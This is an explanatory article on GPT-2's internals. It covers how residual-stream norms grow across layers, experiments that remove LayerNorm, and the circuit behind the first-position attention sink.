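# How GPT-2's internal representations change from layer to layer

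## What is GPT-2, and what is recorded at each layer?

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2's vocabulary contains 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained the models only to predict the next token, using 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. They collected the pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well.

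OpenAI released the models one size at a time because it feared that people would use them to write fake news. The largest came last, on 5 November 2019 according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI published that model's code and weights at the same time, so anyone can run GPT-2 and look at every number it computes between input and output.

All four models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that have the same structure but separate weights. The models differ in the number of blocks and in width, the number of values in the vector that represents each token.

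| Model | Parameters | Blocks | Width | Neurons per block | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

Older papers often list the two smallest GPT-2 models as having 117M and 345M parameters. OpenAI later said those figures came from a counting error, so "GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" are the same model.

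### One token's path through the model

GPT-2's tokenizer splits the text "Hello world" into two tokens, "Hello" and " world", which Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists as vocabulary entries 15496 and 995. (With a space before it, "Hello" becomes entry 18435, a different token with a different vector.) For " world", GPT-2 Small looks up row 995 of its embedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry. It then adds a second row of 768 numbers that represents the second position in the text. There are 1,024 of these position rows, so GPT-2 can handle at most 1,024 tokens at once. The sum of the two rows is state 0 for " world", which does not yet contain any information about "Hello".

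Twelve blocks then change the vector, each in two steps:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x))$$

$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x'))$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the block and $x''$ is the vector that leaves it. LN is LayerNorm, which normalises its input, and Attn and MLP are the block's two sublayers.

Information moves between positions only through attention. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads per block. From each position's normalised vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of 64 numbers. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, divides the results by 8 (the square root of 64), and turns them into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. The block joins the 12 heads' outputs into 768 numbers, and an output matrix mixes these into one vector.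 Because heads cannot use later positions, the states of "Hello" are the same whatever comes after it.

The MLP, or feed-forward sublayer, works on each position separately. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, gives its formula for GPT-2:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \mathrm{GELU}(zW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands 768 numbers to 3,072, and $W_2$ brings them back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. It has an input direction (a column of $W_1$), and the better the incoming vector lines up with that direction, the larger the input to the GELU function. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. An input of 3 gives 2.996, an input of −1 gives −0.16, and an input of −3 gives almost 0. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales the neuron's output direction (a row of $W_2$). The MLP's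 output is the sum of all 3,072 scaled directions plus a constant vector.

Before a vector enters a sublayer, LayerNorm subtracts the mean from its coordinates, divides the results by their root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Without the learned weights and biases, (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In GPT-2 Small, the division gives every state a length of √768, about 27.7, so sublayers receive no information about its original length. But the longer a state is, the less an addition of fixed size can change its direction, and GPT-2's states grow much longer with depth.

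LayerNorm also makes the model harder to analyse, because its division step makes every coordinate depend on all the others. It can't simply be switched off in a trained model, but Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gradually removed it from GPT-2 Small while continuing to train the model. The final prediction loss on web text was 3.014, compared with 2.989 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. This small gap suggests that GPT-2 Small can do most of what it does without LayerNorm once its weights have adjusted.

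After block 12, the model applies a final LayerNorm and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 is the transpose of the embedding matrix. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives a probability for each candidate for the third token.

### The residual stream

Because both sublayers add to the vector and never replace it, the last state is a plain sum:

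$$x_{12} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{12} (a_l + m_l)$$

where $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention sublayer and the MLP in block $l$. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made this way of looking at transformers common in 2021, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In their picture the running vector is a shared channel, the residual stream, from which every sublayer reads and to which it writes. D'Souza compares it to a working memory.

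Radford and colleagues moved LayerNorm from its earlier position to the input of each sublayer, which leaves the residual stream unnormalised until the end of the network. They also multiplied the initial weights of the residual layers by $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of those layers, because contributions to the stream accumulate with depth.

The additive form is also why it makes sense to compare layers. The blog post *interpreting GPT* points out that a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes and still rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, so that a coordinate in block 3 would be unrelated to the same coordinate in block 9. Adding makes it easy for training to keep a coordinate's meaning the same across layers, but doesn't guarantee it.

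### States, updates and activations

The term "layer activations" in GPT-2 can refer to several quantities. A state is the whole residual stream after a given block. GPT-2 Small has 13 states per token, counting state 0 before the first block, which makes 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers. An update is what one block adds, the difference between two consecutive states, and the 12 updates make 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token. Neuron activations are the values inside the MLPs, and there are 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them per token. A full window of 1,024 tokens has about 10 million state values and 38 million neuron activations, which an ordinary computer can still handle.

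These quantities can give quite different impressions of the same block. If the attention output and the MLP output largely cancel, the update is small even though both outputs may be large. A neuron with a high activation may have little effect if its output vector is short. And a state includes everything that earlier blocks added, so two neighbouring states can look nearly identical even when the block between them made the decisive change. For this reason, D'Souza, who was searching for traces of stereotypes, recorded the sublayer outputs before the model adds them to the stream.

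The word "neuron" has two meanings in research on GPT-2. D'Souza uses it for the coordinates of those recorded outputs, 768 per sublayer, while in much other work on GPT-2 it means only the 3,072 hidden units of each MLP. A result about neurons in one sense is not direct evidence about neurons in the other.

### Recording choices that change the numbers

Layer numbers can be ambiguous because some people count from 1 and others from 0. If we count from 1, GPT-2 Small has blocks 1 to 12, and state 12 is the vector after block 12. Programmers tend to count from 0, and *interpreting GPT* does so in its plots, numbering the 48 blocks of GPT-2 XL from 0 to 47. Under that numbering, "layer 11" of GPT-2 Small is the block we called 12. But in a list of states that starts with the embeddings as entry 0, entry 11 is the output of block 11, so "layer 11" can refer to either block's output.

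Most people load GPT-2 through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list of 13 "hidden states", one for the embeddings and one for each layer. In release 3.1.0, the last entry is of a different kind from the other 12, as Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows. The loop stores the running vector just before each block, which gives states 0 to 11. After block 12, the code applies the final LayerNorm before storing the thirteenth entry, so the list never includes the raw state 12. A developer of the library, zucchini-nlp, later described the same convention for language models in general, while most vision models return the vector from before the last normalisation.

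Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page warns that the last entry of the list may differ from the model's separately returned final state, because some models normalise the latter. For GPT-2 in release 3.1.0, both are the same normalised vector, so comparing them does not reveal the normalisation. Because the last entry is normalised, the length of the states changes abruptly at the last layer, and subtracting the last two entries gives a meaningless "update" for block 12. The logit lens, which reads earlier states as predictions by passing them through the final LayerNorm and unembedding, would normalise the last entry twice. Recording the output of block 12 directly avoids these problems.

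Many studies use one vector per sentence instead of one per token, which they get by pooling the token vectors in one of several ways. Mean pooling weights every token equally, including the first, whose states are unlike all the others. Last-token pooling uses the only position that has access to the whole text. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate across positions, so the resulting vector may not match that of any single token. D'Souza tried mean and maximum pooling for a classifier that distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences, and found maximum pooling slightly better. This result comes from one classification task and gives no reason to expect maximum pooling to be better for measuring, say, how far states move between blocks.

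The library TransformerLens, which its developers built for research on model internals, gives access to every intermediate value. By default it also rewrites the weights as it loads them. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* page, the rewriting leaves the model's predicted probabilities as they were, but it does alter several of the quantities that people record:

- It folds LayerNorm's learned weights and biases into the next matrix. The output of the LayerNorm step changes, and the result of the matrix multiplication does not.
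- It removes the mean from everything that sublayers write to the residual stream. This is harmless to the model, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, but it changes the states. A state of (2, 4, 6) would turn into (−2, 0, 2), and its length would drop from 7.5 to 2.8.
- It centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts all logits at a position by the same amount.
- It moves a constant part of each attention head's output into a bias of the whole sublayer, so single heads look different and their sum stays the same.

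This processing leaves neuron activations unchanged, apart from rounding, but it changes the lengths and angles of states, so a norm from TransformerLens can't be compared directly with one from Hugging Face. Researchers who want the original weights can load the model without processing. TransformerLens also puts a special start token in front of any text by default, which moves every real token one place along and puts the start token in the unusual first position.

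### Cosine similarity, entropy and KL divergence

These measures recur throughout the literature on GPT-2's layers. A toy model with states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words can illustrate all of them. Its state is (2, 1) after an early block and (2, 4) after the last block. Suppose the output step turns the early state into the probabilities $Q$ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the last state into $P$ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

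Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of the two states is (2·2 + 1·4) / (√5 · √20) = 8/10 = 0.8. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. Doubling the length of either vector leaves the score unchanged, so cosine similarity does not measure growth in length.

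Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The early prediction has an entropy of 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three words, and the final prediction has an entropy of 0.92 bits. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the maximum is 15.6 bits. Low entropy means the prediction is confident, though it may well be wrong. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) applies the same formula to the singular values of weight matrices to estimate how many directions a matrix effectively uses. Two papers that report "entropy by layer" may therefore have measured unrelated things.

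KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the example it is 0.8·log₂(2) + 2·0.1·log₂(1/3), or 0.48 bits. With $P$ and $Q$ exchanged it is 0.55 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance, and its values across layers don't measure how far the predictions have moved in total. This affected an early analysis of GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*, whose plots seemed to show predictions jumping away from the input after the first block and then moving smoothly towards the output. After a commenter objected, an addendum also measured divergence from the input and found a far smaller jump.

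### Why researchers still use a 2019 model

GPT-2 is tiny and weak by 2026 standards. The small version takes up about half a gigabyte, so researchers can record every neuron, or delete each block in turn, without special hardware. Its weights are open. Far stronger open models now exist, but none has seven years of other people's measurements on the same set of weights, which anyone can use to check a new method or a surprising result.

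Many other models share GPT-2's design. Garbers and Oh compared eleven of them, trained on English, Russian, Vietnamese, Turkish and other languages, to see which patterns recur when the design stays fixed and nearly everything else varies. Across the set, the weight matrices that write to the residual stream grew larger with depth. Garbers and Oh limit this finding to models built like GPT-2, since a model that is much larger or uses a different kind of attention or normalisation could behave differently.

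## How does the size of a token's vector change with depth?

The size of a token's vector is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In GPT-2, the norm grows with depth and is several times as large in the last layers as in the early ones.

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured how the norm of a token's vector grows across the layers of GPT-2 XL. They used dozens of texts that GPT-4 wrote to plausibly resemble GPT-2's training data, plus a few of their own, and recorded the norm of every token's vector at every layer. They excluded the end-of-text token at the first position, whose norm was far larger and followed a different curve. At the other positions, the norm grew by about 4.5% per block between layers 5 and 41. This exponential growth multiplies the norm by 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9, over the 36 blocks.

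Vectors grow faster in GPT-2 Small. Heimersheim had earlier measured the standard deviation of their coordinates, which equals the norm divided by √768 if the coordinates have a mean of zero. It rose from about 2 after the first block to nearly 16 after the last, an average of 21% per block. The percentage increased with depth, so the growth was faster than exponential. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports less total growth, a factor of 4.3 over the layers it analysed, so the figure depends on the method of measurement.

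Growth of this kind is common in models that normalise the input of each sublayer, as GPT-2 does. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) measured the average norm over 10 million tokens and confirmed that it rises across layers. But the amount of growth varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* measured a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Heimersheim and Turner had expected the norm to rise everywhere, but found that it falls in the later layers of some models from the research group EleutherAI.

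### What one update does to the norm

Two numbers determine how a block changes the norm. If $x$ is the state before the block and $u$ is the update, they are the update's relative length $r$ and its cosine with the incoming state, $c$:

$$r = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad c = \cos(u, x)$$

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used both to compare the contributions of layers. The growth of the norm follows from them exactly, by a formula that Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, derives by squaring the sum $x + u$:

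$$\frac{\lVert x+u\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} = \sqrt{1 + 2cr + r^2}$$

An update that points in the same direction as the state must be 4.5% as long as the state to lengthen it by 4.5%. A perpendicular update must be about 30% as long to produce the same growth, because √(1 + 0.303²) ≈ 1.045. The table lists some other combinations of update length and direction that produce this growth, and how far each one turns the state.

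| Cosine of update with state | Relative length needed | Change in the state's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0° |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 4° |
| 0.2 | 16% | 9° |
| 0 | 30% | 17° |
| −0.2 | 56% | 32° |

The growth rate alone is a poor measure of how much a block changes a state. A block in GPT-2 XL could produce 4.5% growth by stretching the vector without changing its direction, and the next LayerNorm would then undo almost all of the change. It could also produce the same growth while replacing much of the vector's content.

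Heimersheim and Turner partly distinguished these cases by comparing the norms of the attention and MLP outputs with the growth of the stream. Outputs of that size would produce far too little growth if they were perpendicular to the stream, and far too much if they pointed exactly along it. The updates must therefore, on the whole, have a positive cosine with the incoming state, though Heimersheim and Turner did not measure the cosine.

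The formula also shows why the norm usually grows. The norm shrinks only if $c$ is below $-r/2$, so an update with 30% of the state's length must have a cosine below −0.15 to shrink it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as a geometric bias of addition, which becomes stronger when updates correlate positively with the stream. A positive correlation is unsurprising because each layer computes its update from the stream.

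Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine near zero as a block writing something new, a negative cosine as erasing existing content, and a positive one as strengthening it. They note that this reading is only approximate. A model may store many features in overlapping directions, and the cosine doesn't reveal new content if the same update also strengthens or erases old content. The cosine can also be zero when nothing new is added. For example, if the state is (3, 3) and the update is (1, −1), the cosine is 0, but the update only strengthens the first coordinate and weakens the second.

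Their results are for a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school maths questions. Around the middle of that network, the relative length of the updates dropped sharply and the cosine went from mostly negative to positive. Heimersheim and Turner found no comparable break in GPT-2 XL's growth rate, but $r$ and $c$ could both change while the growth rate stays at 4.5%. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) plots both measures for the GPT-2 family and Pythia on a multi-step reasoning task. In almost all Pythia models, the cosine was markedly lower for questions with more steps, so these measures depend on the text as well as the model.

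### Larger weights, or information that gets past LayerNorm?

Some growth occurs even without training. In a network with random weights, LayerNorm gives every sublayer an input of standard length, so all updates have roughly the same length. The updates are also nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, because random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost always are. Each block therefore adds about the same amount to the squared norm, and the norm grows like the square root of depth. If the first state and each block's update had length 1, the first block would lengthen the state by 41% and the twelfth by 4%.

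Everett ran the same prompt through GPT-2 Small and Medium, once with random weights and once with OpenAI's trained weights. The vectors' norms grew faster with depth in the trained models, and most of the additional growth came in the final blocks. The growth in each block varied with token position, but the contrast with the random networks was clear. Training must have made the later updates longer, aligned them more closely with the vectors they are added to, or both.

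Longer updates are the harder part to explain. Without LayerNorm, a longer state would naturally lead to longer outputs, and exponential growth would follow. But LayerNorm removes the length before a sublayer reads the vector. Heimersheim and Turner considered two ways in which outputs could grow anyway:

1. The later blocks have larger weights, so they produce larger outputs from inputs of the same length.
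2. Some property of the state survives LayerNorm and makes the outputs larger. Their example is the number of features that the state contains.

The second explanation is that if states gathered more features with depth, outputs could grow with no change in the weights. For example, the vectors (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have a mean of zero and a length of 2, so they are still equally long after LayerNorm normalizes them. Suppose one neuron's input is the difference between the first two coordinates, another's is the difference between the last two, and each outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. The first vector activates one neuron and the second activates both, so the outputs have lengths of 1 and 1.41. This result depends on the activation function, though. With GELU, which GPT-2 uses, the output lengths would be 2.82 and 2.76, so the vector with two features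 would give the slightly shorter output.

To decide between the two, Heimersheim and Turner tested whether the growth is already present in the weights. For attention, they multiplied each head's value matrix by its part of the output matrix. The Frobenius norm of this product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures how large the head's output is for a typical random input. In GPT-2 XL these norms grew with depth at about the same exponential rate as the real attention outputs, which supports the first explanation. But when they fed random vectors through all 25 heads of a block, the summed output was five times as long as the real one. They suggested that real heads may put much of their attention on the first position and get only a small vector from it, or that random vectors are a poor substitute for real states. The test also leaves out what determines where each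 head attends.

The MLP test used random inputs with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at every layer, so any growth in the outputs with depth had to come from the weights. The outputs did grow, but they matched the growth rate of the real MLP outputs only in layers 30 to 43. They were also much too large again, and the random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real states did. The random vectors might contain "more features" in the sense of the second explanation, so the test doesn't rule out that explanation.

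Heimersheim and Turner then looked for the responsible MLP weights and were surprised that none of the matrices they examined grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons, meaning those whose input to GELU is positive, did grow exponentially. It also did so with random inputs, so this growth is a property of the weights, even though it doesn't show in the size of the matrices. But the share rose exponentially only from layer 5 to about layer 20, which doesn't overlap with the range where random inputs reproduced the growth of the outputs. They concluded that the weights account for a large part of the growth, but said they did not fully understand the mechanism.

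Weight measurements from all four models suggest that the mechanism behind the growth of token vectors may differ with model size. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) found that the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth, while those that read from it stay about constant or drop early and then level off. Garbers and Oh later saw the writing matrices grow in their eleven models of GPT-2's design as well. But in Conjecture's measurements, this growth was far weaker in GPT-2 Large and XL than in Small and Medium. Larger writing matrices are therefore a good candidate explanation for the steep growth of token vectors in GPT-2 Small, but a less complete one for GPT-2 XL.

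LayerNorm's learned weights are another possible source. Heimersheim and Turner used TransformerLens, which folds these weights into the next matrix, so the growth they found in the attention matrices may partly come from LayerNorm. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that LayerNorm's weights are the source of large outputs in general. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but developers often exempt LayerNorm's weights from it. Scaling up 1,600 LayerNorm weights would then avoid the penalty for scaling up the millions of entries in the matrices.

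### Dilution instead of deletion

The norm matters even though every sublayer reads a normalised vector, because information written earlier can make up a smaller share of the state as the state grows, and normalisation preserves these proportions. Suppose an early block of GPT-2 XL adds a vector of length 10, carrying some piece of information, to produce a state of length 50. Leaving aside its learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the state to a length of 40 (the square root of 1,600), so the next sublayer receives the information with a length of 8. If the state then grows 4.9-fold to 245 and no block changes this information, a later sublayer receives it with a length of about 1.6. The growth has diluted the information without deleting it, so a sublayer with large enough weights in that direction could still read it.

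A block can in principle delete an earlier vector by writing its exact opposite, but the opposite must have the right length, and LayerNorm removes the scale needed to determine it. In the example, a sublayer that receives the information with a length of 8 should write −10 along its direction. If the state had a length of 100 and the information a length of 20, the sublayer would receive exactly the same input but should write −20. Making new features 4.5% larger so that they outweigh the old ones is easy because it doesn't require this precision. This is Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation for why training produces growth.

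Heimersheim and Turner's explanation, that states grow because old content is hard to delete, is plausible, but they present it only as a guess. One problem is that LayerNorm may not hide a state's scale very well. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that the standard deviation of a state at a given layer varies little between texts, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. A block with weights tuned to the typical scale at its depth could therefore usually cancel most of an old vector. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* makes a similar point about the length of updates. A layer can match its updates to the stream's average norm, and they are the wrong length only for tokens with an unusually long or short state. Heimersheim and Turner proposed that some EleutherAI models predict the scale well enough to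 cancel old content, which would explain those models' falling norms. It would also mean that the difficulty of deletion doesn't force a model's states to grow.

A second possible explanation doesn't require forgetting to be useful. An update of fixed length turns a longer state less, so later blocks need longer updates to have the same influence as earlier ones. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* makes this argument with independent contributions of length 1. After $L$ of them, the state has a length of about √L, so the next layer needs an output of about that length to be able to overwrite it. Longer updates also lengthen the state further, so the block after that needs a still longer update. GPT-2 XL's updates stay well short of overwriting the state. An update as long as the state and perpendicular to it would lengthen the state by 41%, rather than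 the observed 4.5%.

Many designers of newer models treat the growth as a defect because it tends to leave late layers with little influence. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the growth well known and lists two kinds of remedy. Some designs shrink what enters or leaves each block, for example by multiplying LayerNorm's output by a factor that falls with depth. Others replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones or with a learned combination of earlier layers' outputs.

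### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The arguments about dilution and hidden scale all depend on LayerNorm, so it's informative to see what happens to GPT-2 without it. Heimersheim, who carried out Apollo Research's removal of LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small, replaced the division by each token's own standard deviation with division by a constant, the average for that place in the network. Everything else in LayerNorm is linear and can merge into the neighbouring weights. Doing this to the whole of GPT-2 Small at once destroyed the model beyond repair. Its loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. (The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, about 3 for GPT-2 Small.)

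Heimersheim successfully removed the LayerNorms one at a time. Each removal raised the loss, sometimes to around 20, but further training brought it back down. He at first used a separate constant for the first position and, in one part of attention, for end-of-text tokens, then removed these exceptions at the end. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU, and raised the loss on web text by about 0.03. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the best model without LayerNorm scored 29.5%, compared with 30.0% for a copy given equivalent training with LayerNorm.

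Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes. They added a penalty during training for differences in standard deviation between tokens, without which the method had not worked on the larger models. Their losses on web text were:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
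|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 in loss means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 2.5%. The models without LayerNorm beat the originals only because they had extra training on this kind of text. The increase persisted with longer training, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit. The one large failure was on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, where GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident.

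These results concern differences between tokens more than growth with depth. Each place in the network has its own constant, so a late block still divides its input by a larger number than an early one does. The change removed the adjustment to each individual token, and the models performed almost as well without it once training had adapted their weights. The norms also adapted, and in GPT-2 Medium the first position's norm stayed between about 300 and 500, whereas it reached 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm. A model of GPT-2's size and ability can therefore work without token-by-token rescaling, but the original GPT-2's weights depend on it, as the collapse after sudden removal shows.

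The original GPT-2 models use the size of a token's final vector to adjust how confident their predictions are. The final LayerNorm divides the vector by its size before the unembedding, so lengthening the vector without favouring particular tokens makes the logits smaller and the prediction less certain. Some neurons in the last block do this. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original GPT-2 Medium but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the probabilities it assigned matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the effect of these neurons is only part of the reason.

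The final LayerNorm also fixes the scale of the output during training. Suppose the logits for three candidate tokens are 2, 1 and 0, and the first token is correct. Its probability is 67%, and doubling all three logits raises it to 87%. Without the final LayerNorm, a model could reduce its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly by making its last state longer. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, proved that training pushes the model to do this and that the final LayerNorm removes that pressure. In each GPT-2 model, they gradually removed all the LayerNorms inside the blocks at the same time and kept the final one. The losses on web text were similar to those of Baroni and colleagues (3.058 for Small and 2.514 for XL), and GPT-2 XL's average loss on The Pile was an ordinary 2.53.

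All of these models had LayerNorm for most of their training. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from the start without it became unstable. The states stayed within a safe range, and the instability appeared to come from the training signal growing as it passed backwards through the blocks. Normalising only the inputs to the attention heads' queries and keys kept training stable, but the final loss was 3.21 to 3.23, compared with 3.03 to 3.06 for the standard design.

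## Why does the first position behave differently?

In the middle blocks of GPT-2, the vector at the first position of a text is many times longer than the others, and a few coordinates account for nearly all of its length. Dial (2025) found in *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* that coordinate 447 in GPT-2 Small reaches about 3,000 at the first position. Values at later positions are typically a hundred times smaller. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named such values massive activations and loosely defined them as values above 100 that are also around 1,000 times the median of their state. Some models also have them at full stops, line breaks or words such as "and", but GPT-2 has them only at the first position.

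Most attention heads in these blocks also put much of their attention on the first position, whatever token it holds. Researchers call this an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the first position in GPT-2 Medium received 52% of all attention and was the most attended position for 76% of the combinations of a head and a query token. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* reports that attention in GPT-2 XL is much more even in roughly the first eight blocks and at the very end.

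Van Aken, Winter and colleagues found signs of this in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), when they plotted the token vectors of a GPT-2 Small they had fine-tuned to answer questions. They reduced each layer's vectors to two dimensions and got two clusters, one with only the first token and one with all the rest, at every layer except the embeddings, the first block and the last block. Because the outlier hid everything else in the plots, they left the first token out of the rest of their analysis.

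### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

The first position can attend only to itself, so its states depend on nothing but its token and its position embedding. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 Small to the position embedding, in four steps:

1. GPT-2 adds the first position embedding, $p_1$, to the embedding of whatever token comes first.
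2. The MLP in block 1 turns $p_1$ into a vector with a few extreme values. Most coordinates of $\mathrm{MLP}(p_1) + p_1$ are near zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 each lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
3. The extreme values stay in the residual stream, and LayerNorm makes them dominate what later blocks read. If one coordinate is 3,000 and the other 767 are around 2, LayerNorm divides them all by about 108. That leaves one value of about 27.7 and 767 values close to zero, so heads receive nearly the same vector whatever the first token was.
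4. In later blocks, the heads' key weights turn this vector into a key that matches a constant part of every query.

The constant part is the query bias, $b_Q$, a learned vector that a head adds to each query. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors that the head reads at positions $i$ and $j$, the score that determines how much $i$ attends to $j$ is

$$s_{i \to j} = (x_i W_q + b_Q) \cdot (x_j W_k + b_K)$$

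Multiplying this out gives four terms, and the one that produces the sink is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_k^\top x_j^\top$$

This term does not contain $x_i$, so it changes position $j$'s score by the same amount for every token that attends to $j$. For each head, $b_Q W_k^\top$ is a fixed list of 768 numbers. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in almost all blocks these numbers are largest at the coordinates where the first position has its extreme values. The first position's position signal gives a key that points in a similar direction to the query bias, while later positions' signals give keys that point away from it.

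A moderate match is enough to produce a strong sink. Suppose the list has a 1 at coordinate 447, the first position has 27.7 there, and nothing else contributes to the scores. The first position's score is then 27.7, which GPT-2 divides by 8 to get 3.46. A token at position 30 can attend to 30 positions, and the softmax gives the first of them a weight of e^3.46 / (e^3.46 + 29), or 52%.

### Breaking the circuit

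To test this explanation, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed parts of the model while it processed 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, split equally between ordinary sentences, maths problems and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each input to the first position, across all heads in blocks 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
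| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position embedding with the second | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position signals in the same place | 0.557 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
| Zero the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
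| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Evenly spread attention would give about 0.034. Replacing the first position embedding therefore removes the sink completely, while removing the token's own embedding does almost nothing. The swaps show that later blocks respond to the signal as processed by the MLP, not to the raw position embedding. The control with random key weights shows that the three coordinates in particular matter. Removing the query biases still leaves 0.251, about seven times the even share, so other parts of the model also contribute. The 0.283 without MLPs is harder to interpret, because skipping every MLP disrupts much more than the sink.

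Dial tested coordinate 447 on a short prompt by slightly increasing its value at the first position, just after LayerNorm. In layers 4 to 11, attention to that position rose for 99.9% of heads and tokens.

His measurements also complicate the explanation based on block 1, because most of the growth in coordinate 447 comes from the MLP in what he calls layer 2. That is the second or third block, depending on where the count starts. This fits the 2019 plots, where the first token did not yet stand apart after block 1. Ran-Milo and colleagues observed that later MLPs process the position signal in a similar way, but described their effect as weaker. Most likely, block 1 marks the first position and a later MLP greatly amplifies the mark. The swap experiment supports block 1's role, since changing only the output of its MLP was enough to move the sink.

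### What might the sink be for?

The circuit explains how GPT-2 Small produces a sink, but not why models learn one during training. Kaul and colleagues attribute the sink to the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. The first position is convenient for unneeded attention because every token can attend to it. Dial found that in GPT-2 Small's middle blocks, the first position's value vectors are much shorter than those of other positions. A head that attends mostly to the first position therefore adds little to the residual stream. This supports Heimersheim and Turner's guess about why real attention outputs were so much smaller than those they got from random vectors.

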